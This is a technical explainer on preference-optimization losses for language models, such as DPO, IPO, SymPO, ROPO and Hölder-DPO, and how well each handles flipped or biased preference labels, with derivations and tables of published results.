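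Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. In standard datasets most of the soft labels were above 0.95, so they built closer pairs by matching the original winners against responses from PaLM 2-L. They also made a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, from a collection named Plasma Plan. These are the win rates against PaLM 2-L's own responses, in percent:

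| Dataset | DPO with hard labels | Soft-label DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |

On Plasma Plan, the win rates against plans written by GPT-4 were 66.2% for DPO, 35.7% for soft-label DPO and 72.4% for geometric DPO. Yet soft-label DPO had the highest average accuracy of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer.

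Furuta and colleagues explain this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which the training data peaked in a low-reward region. Soft-label DPO fitted the preferences well, but its most likely action, which greedy decoding would pick, stayed at that peak. The other two losses moved the policy toward high reward. I think this difference reflects how far each policy moves from the reference more than a defect of soft labels. A lower β would also have moved the soft-label policy toward high reward.

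The main experiments did not deliberately introduce label errors. PaLM 2-L supplied both the soft and hard labels and judged the trained models' outputs, so a model that had copied PaLM 2-L's biases would have scored well. The results support using degrees of preference in training, but they don't test robustness to incorrect labels.

A further experiment used the model's own probability σ(d) as q. Geometric DPO improved the model, while DPO with the same preferences converted to hard labels made it worse. Soft-label DPO can't learn in this setting, because q − σ(d) is zero when q is the model's current σ(d). Geometric DPO strengthens whatever the model already prefers, including its mistaken preferences.

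### IPO, a fixed target for every pair

IPO uses no grades, but it also gives each pair a finite target. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it because DPO's penalty for leaving the reference policy loses its force when preferences look certain. If every label on a pair favours A, DPO drives B's probability to zero whatever the value of β. With one label per pair, every preference looks certain. Up to a constant factor, the IPO loss is

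IPO loss = (d − ½)².

The margin of ½ corresponds to a difference of 1/(2β) in log probability ratio, so β now controls how far the model moves.

The effect of random flips is easy to derive. Suppose a share s of the labels on a pair favours A. The average loss is s(d − ½)² + (1 − s)(d + ½)², and it is lowest at d = s − ½. Flips change s to (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s), and subtracting ½ from this gives

(1 − 2ε)(s − ½).

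Label flips multiply every margin by 1 − 2ε, even when each response appears in many comparisons. Azar and colleagues show that if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same source, IPO's large-sample margin between responses A and B is A's average win probability against that source minus B's. Flipping labels with probability ε turns a win probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The constant ε cancels in the difference, leaving the factor 1 − 2ε.

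Dividing the margin by β gives the difference in log probability ratio, so training on noisy labels with β has the same effect as training on clean labels with β/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, for example, β = 0.1 on noisy labels is like β = 0.167 on clean ones. A developer who tunes β may therefore correct for random flips without knowing the flip rate. The correction that Chowdhury and colleagues apply to IPO makes the same adjustment explicitly, by raising the target from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.625 at ε = 0.1.

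A common factor can't change the order of the responses. In the earlier four-answer example, where labellers compared only A with D, B with C, and C with D, flips put B ahead of A under DPO. Under IPO they don't change the order, but IPO ranks B first even on clean labels. It puts A 0.49 above D, but it puts B 0.40 above C and C 0.40 above D, so B ends up 0.80 above D. A single comparison can contribute at most ½, so A's overwhelming win over D can't match the two clear wins that separate B from D.

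The equivalence with β also requires every pair to have the same flip rate. If labellers flip 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, the margins are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.2, and no single β restores both. A length preference that all labellers share doesn't shrink the margins.

Furuta and colleagues note that Azar and colleagues also discuss a version with soft labels, in which the target is q − ½. The experiments by Azar and colleagues used three or four possible actions and no language model. With three actions and one label for each pair, DPO always ended up choosing the top action, whatever β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. These results confirm the argument about overconfidence, but the experiment had no flipped labels.

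### Offsets that grow with the rated gap

An offset loss requires the winner to lead by a certain amount:

offset loss = −log σ(d − m).

The offset m is larger for pairs that annotators rated further apart. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 (2023) with a loss of this form, using the difference in reward in place of d. Its annotators chose from four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applied the idea to DPO.

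With an offset m, the gradient weight is 1 − σ(d − m). At d = 0, an offset of 1 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.73, whether or not the label is correct. If the model already ranks a mislabelled pair correctly, with d = −1, the same offset raises the weight from 0.73 to 0.88.

Offsets also make a model more confident overall. If 82% of labels favour A and every label has an offset of 1, DPO settles at a probability of 0.82 for A, while the offset loss settles at 0.91. rDPO has a similar effect.

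Whether offsets help with noise depends on which errors come with large ratings. An annotator who guesses between two similar answers will probably mark the winner "slightly better", so a wrong guess gets a small offset. An annotator who confuses left and right on an easy pair produces a wrong label with a large offset. If annotators are impressed by long answers, they will rate a long, muddled answer "significantly better" than a short, correct one, and the loss will amplify their bias.

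Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the gap between two scores. The log is negative for gaps below 1, so these pairs get a negative offset and less weight than under DPO. At d = 0, a pair with score gap g has weight g/(1 + g), which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1, 0.50 for a gap of 1, and 0.67 for a gap of 2.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 2, so the offset, which is the log of the gap between two scores, could not exceed log 2, or 0.69. Two positive reviews with scores of 1.9 and 1.8 had an offset of −2.3. Much of the method's effect here must have come from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores. Consistent with this, models trained with the log offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the reference policy, where KL divergence measures how far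 the model has moved. Models trained with the raw gap as the offset, which is never negative, needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward.

To compare the methods, Amini and colleagues varied β and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used offsets, and with 7,500 pairs two-thirds did. In a second experiment, which aimed to reduce toxic text, offsets cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. The gap between the two narrowed at 10,000 pairs.

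Both tests used the same classifier to rank the responses, set the offsets and score the results, so no label was wrong by the standard of the test. The third test used human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 judged the outputs. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, the offset model beat the DPO model 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Sampling error is about 5 points for each figure, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

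### Fitting a reward model's scores

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the separate reward model that DPO had made unnecessary. They train it on the preference labels and then fit the language model's margins to the differences between its scores:

distillation loss = [r(A) − r(B) − d]².

The target is now r(A) − r(B), and soft-label DPO has the same target when q = σ(r(A) − r(B)). Because this target is finite for every pair, it avoids a failure that Fisch and colleagues demonstrate for DPO. If each response appears in only one pair and the model can fit every pair separately, DPO can reach its lowest loss while giving the winning responses almost no probability, as long as the losing responses become even less likely.

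The second stage of training doesn't use the labels, so any protection against wrong labels has to come from the reward model. If the reward model learns rules that apply across many pairs, an isolated flipped label will barely change its scores. Random flips at a constant rate will still shrink the score differences, as they do in DPO. The reward model will also learn a shared preference for length, because that too is a rule that applies across many pairs.

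To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic variant that uses a set of plausible reward models. The goal is a policy whose improvement over the reference is as large as possible under the least favourable model in the set. They prove that the solution is to take the policy that is optimal for each reward model and choose the one closest to the reference policy. In practice, they minimize

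(smallest distillation loss over the set) + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where the second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy π₀. The penalty has a use even with one reward model, because it then guards against all reward functions that nearly agree with that model.

Their experiment resembles a setting with correlated error more closely than the others do. They trained an oracle reward model on Reddit TL;DR, relabelled every pair with it, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80%. For one variant, they trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of long winners, so that the models would differ in sensitivity to length. The oracle then scored the summaries that each trained policy wrote. Distillation, and the pessimistic variants in particular, did significantly better than DPO and IPO on the skewed datasets,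 and about as well on unskewed data.

But every label in this experiment agreed with the oracle. The selection made length a misleading clue, but a reward model could still learn what the oracle valued from the correct labels. If labellers themselves prefer longer responses, the labels no longer contain the information needed to correct for length. The set of five reward models also required knowing in advance that length was the attribute to correct for.

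### DPO-PRO, a guard against errors in the soft label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the possibility that q itself is wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, considers every probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. The constant ρ sets how much error to allow for. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case always lies at an edge of the range. If the model currently prefers A, the worst case is q − √(ρq(1 − q)). If it prefers B, the sign changes to plus. In both cases the method clips the result to stay between 0 and 1.

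When the range includes 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, because any preference meets a worst case that points the other way. With ρ = 0.1, this happens for every q between 0.35 and 0.65. Outside that range, the target margin is smaller than under soft-label DPO:

| Soft label q | Worst case when the model prefers A | Target margin, soft-label DPO | Target margin, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
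| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The allowance for error shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. It is zero for a hard label, so the loss becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who want protection against errors in hard labels smooth those labels first.

DPO-PRO's adjustment to the soft label always works against the model's current preference, even when the model is right and the label is wrong. Suppose the soft label is q = 0.95 for the worse response and the model prefers the better one by a margin of 4. Soft-label DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.93 in the wrong direction. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 raises the soft label to 1 and the weight to 0.98.

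Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They took a reward model's probabilities as the truth and mixed each one with its reverse, so that the soft label became (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The baselines were DPO and DrDPO, an earlier method that guards against shifts in the whole data distribution. The win rates, in percent, were:

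| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO leads only at α = 0.6, which is a strange test because the mixing reverses the preference in every soft label. It multiplies each label's difference from 0.5 by 1 − 2α = −0.2, so all the labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's target margin is zero for every pair, so its advantage comes from learning as little as possible from the reversed labels.

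DPO-PRO led on the reward model's own scores at α = 0 and α = 0.6. Kim and colleagues first wrote that it led at every noise level, but in their figures DPO and DrDPO scored higher at α = 0.3. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the method, describes the results more cautiously.

Both papers also use a task from a maternal health programme, in which a language model writes the scoring rule that decides which mothers get a limited number of phone calls. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of rules ten times, and q was the share of comparisons in which it chose a given rule. In the first paper, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% to 64% when the researchers added noise at α = 0.3, while DPO's fell from 55% to 45%.

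The second paper used a different model and measured outcomes with human-designed scoring rules. DPO-PRO scored higher than DPO with and without added noise, but the noise improved every method's scores, so the task is a poor test of robustness to noise. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already noisy and that the extra noise discouraged overfitting.

### Five judges who agree on the wrong answer

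Soft labels, offsets and reward scores all have to be calibrated. For example, the favoured response should be better in 80% of pairs with q = 0.8. Their errors also have to be independent, so that they cancel over many pairs and agreement between judges counts as evidence. Asking one judge ten times, as in the health task, measures its consistency but gives a developer little evidence about whether it is right.

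Suppose five AI judges compare a long, muddled answer with a short, correct one, and all five choose the muddled answer. Each judge is right 64% of the time on pairs like this. If their errors were independent and both answers were equally likely to be better before the judges voted, the odds in favour of their choice would be (0.64/0.36)^5, or about 18 to 1. A developer who makes these assumptions sets q = 0.95 for the muddled answer.

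Now suppose that the judges all favour length and always make the same choice. Their five votes contain no more information than one, and their unanimous verdict is right only 64% of the time. The calibrated soft label is 0.64. The difference matters a good deal for the margin that each loss gives the muddled answer:

| Loss | Target margin at q = 0.95 | Target margin at q = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-label DPO | 2.94 | 0.58 |
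| Distillation from a reward model that matches q | 2.94 | 0.58 |
| IPO with soft labels | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Geometric DPO | no limit | no limit |

IPO's margins are on a smaller scale because its target never exceeds 0.5. Geometric DPO has no finite target, but its weight at the start of training falls from 0.45 to 0.14.

None of these losses favours the correct answer, even with the calibrated label. Calibration only limits the damage, and with q = 0.64 DPO-PRO ignores the pair. For DPO-PRO to ignore the pair at q = 0.95, a developer would have to raise ρ to about 4.3, and it would then ignore every pair with a soft label between 0.05 and 0.95.

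A developer can test calibration by carefully checking a sample of pairs, but an overall check can miss a bias shared across pairs. Suppose a judge assigns its choice a probability of 0.95 on every pair in a set and chooses the longer answer in half of them. If it is right 91% of the time when it chooses the longer answer and 99% of the time when it chooses the shorter one, it is right 95% of the time overall and passes the test. Yet nine in ten of its errors favour the longer answer, and adding more pairs won't cancel them out.

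## Bounded losses that need no flip rate

rDPO and the exact likelihood depend on the developer's estimate of the flip rate ε, which is hard to obtain. A symmetric loss does not need this estimate, because its shape makes random flips cancel at any rate below one half. Many symmetric losses are also bounded, so a single wrong label can do only limited harm.

### Why random flips cancel

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) equals the same constant K at every margin d. Let d be the margin measured with the clean label. The average loss on the noisy labels is then

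(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + ε[K − ℓ(d)]

= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εK.

Multiplying a loss by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which model has the lowest loss. The model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels therefore also has the lowest loss on the clean ones, whatever ε is. This holds even if the model is too small to fit every pair. The DPO loss is not symmetric, since ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is 1.39 at d = 0 and 4.04 at d = 4.

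The result comes from research on classification. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply it to preference pairs and call the method SymPO. They consider three symmetric losses:

sigmoid loss = σ(−d)

ramp loss = ½ − d/2, cut off below at 0 and above at 1

unhinged loss = 1 − d

The unhinged loss gives every pair a gradient weight of 1. The other two have these weights:

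| Margin d | DPO (logistic loss) | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 |

Any symmetric loss gives equal weight at d and −d. A wrong label therefore has as much influence as a correct label on a similar pair, and the correct labels have more influence in total because there are more of them. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with 10 backwards labels, the wrong labels dominate under DPO, but the correct labels outweigh them by 1.6 to 0.18 under the sigmoid loss.

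Bounded losses make the model slow to correct its confident mistakes. If it ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 4, a correct label has a weight of only 0.018 under the sigmoid loss and none under the ramp loss. A convex loss would avoid this, but the only losses that are both convex and symmetric are linear, such as the unhinged loss, which has no lower bound.

### Ranking without reward size

Suppose that a share s of the labels on a pair favours response A. The average sigmoid loss is sσ(−d) + (1 − s)σ(d). When s is above one half, this loss keeps falling as d grows, so it has no finite optimum, whether 55% or 99% of labellers prefer A. The size of the majority affects only the size of the gradient, through the factor 2s − 1. The average ramp loss stops falling at a margin of 1 for any majority.

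Symmetric losses can thus recover which response is better but not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards rank all responses correctly, the trained policy earns a higher average reward than the reference policy, because it shifts probability toward better responses. The theorem doesn't quantify the gain, and it requires unlimited data in which every pair of responses can appear.

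That last condition matters in the earlier example with four answers, where labellers never compare A with B directly. The sigmoid and ramp losses correctly order the three pairs that labellers do compare, at any flip rate below one half. But they don't determine the order of A and B, even on clean labels, because that order depends on the sizes of the gaps, which rDPO and the exact likelihood can recover.

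### A test with handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The reward of an image was its digit, and Bradley-Terry probabilities determined the clean labels. They flipped some labels at random and trained a small network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the trained network gave the larger digit the higher reward, averaged over five runs:

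| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses performed best even when no labels were flipped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 9% of the clean labels favour the smaller digit, so the network could overfit those labels too.

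Overfitting probably explains most of the logistic loss's fall to 58.3%. With enough labels on every pair, a network trained with this loss would also rank each pair correctly at a flip rate of 40%. But after 100 passes over one label per pair, the network had probably memorized many wrong labels, and stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap. The sigmoid and ramp losses reduce memorization because their gradients are near zero on a pair that the network firmly ranks against its label.

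Symmetry alone doesn't make a good loss. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it did much worse than the logistic loss on unflipped labels. With the ramp loss, performance fell 21 points as the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, even though flips don't change the loss's theoretical optimum. Random errors do not cancel exactly in a sample of 10,000 pairs. Nishimori and colleagues also report gains over DPO for language models trained on randomly flipped labels.

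### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Now give each pair i its own flip rate εᵢ, which may depend on the prompt and the responses. The derivation above still works pair by pair. The average noisy loss is, up to a constant, the average over pairs of

(1 − 2εᵢ)ℓ(dᵢ).

Training on the noisy labels is therefore the same as training on clean labels with a weight of 1 − 2εᵢ on each pair:

| Flip rate of the pair | Weight of its clean label |
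|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.4 |

If the model can fit each pair separately, it learns the correct ranking for pairs with a flip rate below one half and the reverse ranking for pairs with a flip rate above it. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information about the correct ranking.

A model that learns general rules can learn the wrong preference even when no pair has a flip rate above one half. Suppose it has to choose between preferring longer answers and preferring shorter ones. In 60 pairs the shorter answer is better, but these pairs are hard to judge and have a flip rate of 0.35. In 40 easy pairs the longer answer is better, and the flip rate is 0.05. The hard pairs have a total weight of 60 × 0.3 = 18, and the easy pairs have 40 × 0.9 = 36. The model therefore learns to prefer longer answers, although clean labels would have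 taught it to prefer shorter ones.

### Does SymPO cover asymmetric noise?

Nishimori and colleagues say that their guarantee extends to asymmetric noise, where labels naming the first response flip at one rate and labels naming the second flip at another, both below one half. They argue that this is equivalent to random flips at a single rate, the average of the two weighted by how often each response wins under the clean labels.

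Their proof swaps the two responses in each pair with probability one half. A swap reverses both the label and the sign of the margin, so it leaves the loss unchanged. After the swaps, the average flip rate is the same whether the label marks the first or the second response as preferred. But the theorem for random flips needs the same rate on every pair, not just equal averages, and swapping a pair's responses doesn't make its label any more reliable.

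The argument works if the order in which labellers see the responses has nothing to do with the responses' content. Suppose labellers tend to click on the first response, so that 5% of labels flip when the clean winner comes first and 35% when it comes second. Labellers share this error, but a random order makes it independent of quality. Each clean label then flips 20% of the time on average, and a symmetric loss handles the bias correctly.

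It fails if the order depends on the content. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first. On some type of question, careful labellers prefer it 40% of the time. Labels for GPT-4 never flip, while labels against it flip 40% of the time. The observed share for GPT-4 is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

If the noise were equivalent to random flips, the flip rate would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the observed share would be 0.45. A symmetric loss will in fact learn the wrong ranking, preferring GPT-4's answer, even though both flip rates are below one half.

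Nishimori and colleagues give a more extreme example of asymmetric noise, in which an annotator always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. The flip rate is 0 when GPT-4's answer is better and 1 when it is worse, which lies outside the range their theorem allows. The labels contain no information about quality, and the model learns to prefer GPT-4. Shuffling the responses doesn't help, because the annotator's bias depends on which model wrote an answer, not on its position.

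Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes flips are independent of the pair, even though labels on similar responses are more likely to be wrong. Their guarantee therefore covers random flips and position bias when responses are randomly ordered, but not a shared preference for length or for one model's style.

### ROPO, a mixed loss with filtering

Liang and colleagues combine the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss. With c = 4α/(1 + α)²,

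ROPO loss = −c log σ(d) + αc σ(−d).

The gradient weight is cσ(−d)[1 + ασ(d)], where c scales its maximum to 1. Liang and colleagues use α = 14, so the sigmoid part counts 14 times as much as the DPO part. The weight is close to 1 at d = 0 and falls to 0.31 at d = −4. As d decreases further, the weight levels off at about 0.25 because the DPO part does not shrink for labels that the model contradicts.

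Liang and colleagues assume random flips at a single rate below one half. They prove that flips don't move the optimum of the sigmoid part, but they do move the optimum of the mixed loss. In the earlier example, flips reduce a clean preference of 0.90 to an observed share of 0.82. With the mixed loss, the model's preference settles at 0.99 on the clean labels and 0.98 on the noisy ones. The flips have little effect, but the model is overconfident either way. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss because it produces softer preferences, which they think could help protect minority views.

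The full method also filters the data. After each round of training, it drops the share ρ of pairs with the largest losses, with ρ set to 20%. It then samples three new responses from the model for the prompt of each dropped pair. It pairs each new response with each of the two original responses, always labeling the original as the winner, and adds the one of these six pairs with the smallest loss to the dataset. The assumption that the original response is better becomes less plausible as the model improves.

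In an experiment on TL;DR with artificial flips, 60% of the pairs with the largest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for the DPO loss. An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback shows how much each component contributed to the win rate, in percent:

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Mixed loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
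| Mixed loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Mixed loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

In these figures, changing the loss brought a larger gain than filtering at both 20% and 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component.

ROPO needs no flip rate, but developers still have to choose α, ρ and the number of new responses. Choosing ρ, the share of pairs to filter out, is close to guessing the flip rate, and the method drops 20% of the pairs even if every label is correct. If the labellers share a bias, it may drop correctly labelled pairs. For example, if 80% of labels favour long, muddled answers and the model has learned that preference, the careful labels for short, correct answers have the largest losses. Dropping 20% of the pairs could remove all of them.

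### Dr. DPO, which trusts the pairs the model agrees with

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reweight the pairs within the loss itself. Their method, Dr. DPO, uses

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log mean[σ(d)^(1/β′)],

where the mean runs over the training pairs and β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. Relative to DPO, the gradient weight of each pair gains a factor proportional to σ(d)^(1/β′). A lower β′ therefore discounts contradicted labels more strongly, and a very high β′ brings back DPO. In an example from the paper, one label has a log probability of −0.1 under the model and another, flipped label has −1. With β′ = 0.1, the two factors are about 2 and 0. With the default β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58.

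Dr. DPO trains on a reweighting of the data that gives a high likelihood, and so a low loss. This is closer to the best case, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimizing against the worst case. Robust optimization usually means training on the reweighting that gives the highest loss. DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, does optimize against the worst case.

The mix-up also affects the paper's theorem, which states that the loss on a correctly ranked dataset is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling error. The proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood. Since the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is a lower bound on the loss, up to a constant. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on correct labels.

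A better explanation for the method's robustness is its link to the sigmoid loss. At β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is

−log mean[σ(d)] = −log(1 − mean sigmoid loss),

which falls whenever the mean sigmoid loss falls. Over the whole dataset, the two losses have the same optimum, so default Dr. DPO inherits the protection against random flips. In practice, training computes the mean over each batch, which only rescales that batch's gradient.

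At other settings, the cancellation is no longer exact. For β′ above 1, the loss is minimized at a margin of log(s/(1 − s)) divided by 1 − 1/β′, where s is the observed share for A. With β′ = 2 and s = 0.82, this gives A a probability of 0.95, above the clean preference of 0.90. Wu and colleagues don't model how labels become wrong, but their tests flip them at random. They recommend β′ = 1 as a default and find that the best value falls as the flip rate rises.

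### Hölder-DPO, whose pull on contradicted labels vanishes

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, require a label's influence to approach zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. Statisticians call this property redescending. DPO lacks it, because its weight approaches 1 on such labels. Their own method is

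Hölder-DPO loss = −(1 + γ)σ(d)^γ + γσ(d)^(1 + γ),

with gradient weight

γ(1 + γ)σ(d)^γ [1 − σ(d)]².

For any positive γ, this weight goes to zero at large negative margins. The table shows each loss's weight as a multiple of its weight at d = 0, which removes differences in scale:

| Margin d | DPO | Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | ROPO, α = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
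| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.005 |

Fujisawa and colleagues examine DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, and say that no earlier alignment method is redescending. But according to its gradient formula, Dr. DPO's weight also goes to zero, as do the weights of the sigmoid loss and the exact likelihood.

At the default γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is symmetric, with K = −1, so random flips cancel exactly. At γ = 1, the loss is a squared error, [1 − σ(d)]² − 1, and minimizing it sets σ(d) to the observed share of labels favoring the response, as DPO does. A vanishing gradient alone therefore does not correct for random flips when many people label the same pair. In a film-review test with 40% flips, the average reward was 0.90 at γ = 1 and 0.94 at γ = 2.

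The theory assumes that the flip rate is below one half and that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. The second assumption fails on close pairs. If 70% of labellers prefer A, such a model would still give a flipped label naming B a probability of 0.3.

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate the flip rate and find the wrong labels. Their estimate simplifies to

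1 − mean[σ(d)] × mean[σ(d)^γ] / mean[σ(d)^(1 + γ)].

If the model assigns probability 0 to a share ε of the labels and probability 1 to the rest, the formula gives ε. The method then flags that share of the labels, least probable first. But the estimate depends on γ. When the true flip rate was 0.4, the estimate was 0.24 with γ = 2 and 0.44 with γ = 8.

On the original HH-RLHF labels, the estimated flip rate was about 25%. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate of every method tested, as judged by GPT-4. But in the flagged pairs, both responses often supplied information for a harmful request, so many of these pairs may have had no clearly better response rather than a flipped label. The formula can't distinguish these cases. If labellers split 70 to 30 on every pair and the model becomes certain of each majority choice, the estimated flip rate is 30% even when nobody has made a mistake.

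Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion in the data as the truth and dissent as noise. If every labeller always chose the longer answer, a model that learned this rule would agree with all the labels, and the estimated flip rate would be close to zero.

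## Losses that estimate how reliable each pair is

If a developer knew the flip rate of each pair, a loss could give full weight to labels on easy pairs, give less weight to labels on hard ones, and reverse labels that are more likely wrong than right. Five losses estimate the reliability of pairs or annotators during training, without extra labels. They mainly treat a label as suspect when the model ranks the two responses the other way. They therefore cannot find flips on close pairs, and they can help only once the model has learned mostly correct preferences.

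### FA-DPO, a flip probability predicted from features

Xu and colleagues start from the exact likelihood and give each pair i its own flip probability εᵢ. They call the method flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO:

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − εᵢ)σ(d) + εᵢσ(−d)].

At d = 0, the gradient weight is 0.5 − εᵢ. A pair with εᵢ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.4, and a pair with εᵢ = 0.5 has a weight of 0. At εᵢ = 0.7, the weight is −0.2, which pushes the model toward the response labeled as rejected.

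One label is too little data to estimate a separate εᵢ for each pair, so Xu and colleagues predict εᵢ by logistic regression from six numbers. These are the average and the absolute difference, across the two responses, of length, log probability, and DPO reward, β log(π/π₀). With so few parameters, the regression can learn that certain kinds of pairs are unreliable, but it can't dismiss an individual label as noise.

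Xu and colleagues begin training with a warm-up on ordinary DPO because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. The form of the loss is another reason for the warm-up. When d = 0, the predicted probability of the observed label is ½ for any εᵢ, so the labels give no information about the flip probabilities until the margins move away from zero.

After the warm-up, training alternates between batches that update the regression with the language model fixed and batches that update the language model on the FA-DPO loss with the regression fixed. The regression raises εᵢ where the model's preference disagrees with the label and lowers it where the two agree. If the model's preferences disagree with many labels on long answers, the regression raises the flip probability for all long answers, which gives their labels less weight.

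Xu and colleagues tested the warm-up on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better winning responses, after adding 20% content-dependent flips. Accuracy on clean pairs was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it, depending on the number of batches in each phase.

### Difficulty without direction

All six features are averages or absolute differences, so swapping the two responses doesn't change them. Xu and colleagues chose such features because the order of the responses in a dataset can be arbitrary. As a result, the flip probability can depend on how hard a pair is to judge, but not on which response the label favours.

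This is enough if labellers flip 5% of labels on short answers and 35% on long ones, because the regression can raise εᵢ with average length. It fails if labellers favour the longer response in a pair. Suppose 100 pairs have identical features and the longer response is better in half of them. If labellers reverse 40% of the clean labels for the shorter response and none of those for the longer one, the dataset has 70 labels for the longer response, 20 of them wrong, and 30 labels for the shorter one, all correct.

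FA-DPO has to give all 100 pairs the same flip probability. At the true average of 0.2, every label has a weight of 0.3 at d = 0, so the labels that favor longer responses outweigh the others by 70 to 30, just as they do under DPO. Correcting the bias would require raising the flip probability only for the labels that favor longer responses, which takes a feature that changes sign when the responses are swapped, such as the winner's length minus the loser's.

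### What the theorems for FA-DPO assume

Xu and colleagues prove that with the right flip probabilities, the FA-DPO loss on noisy data has the same optimum as the DPO loss on clean data. Their proof assumes that the margin of every pair can vary freely, so the result can fail badly for a model that has to apply one rule to many pairs.

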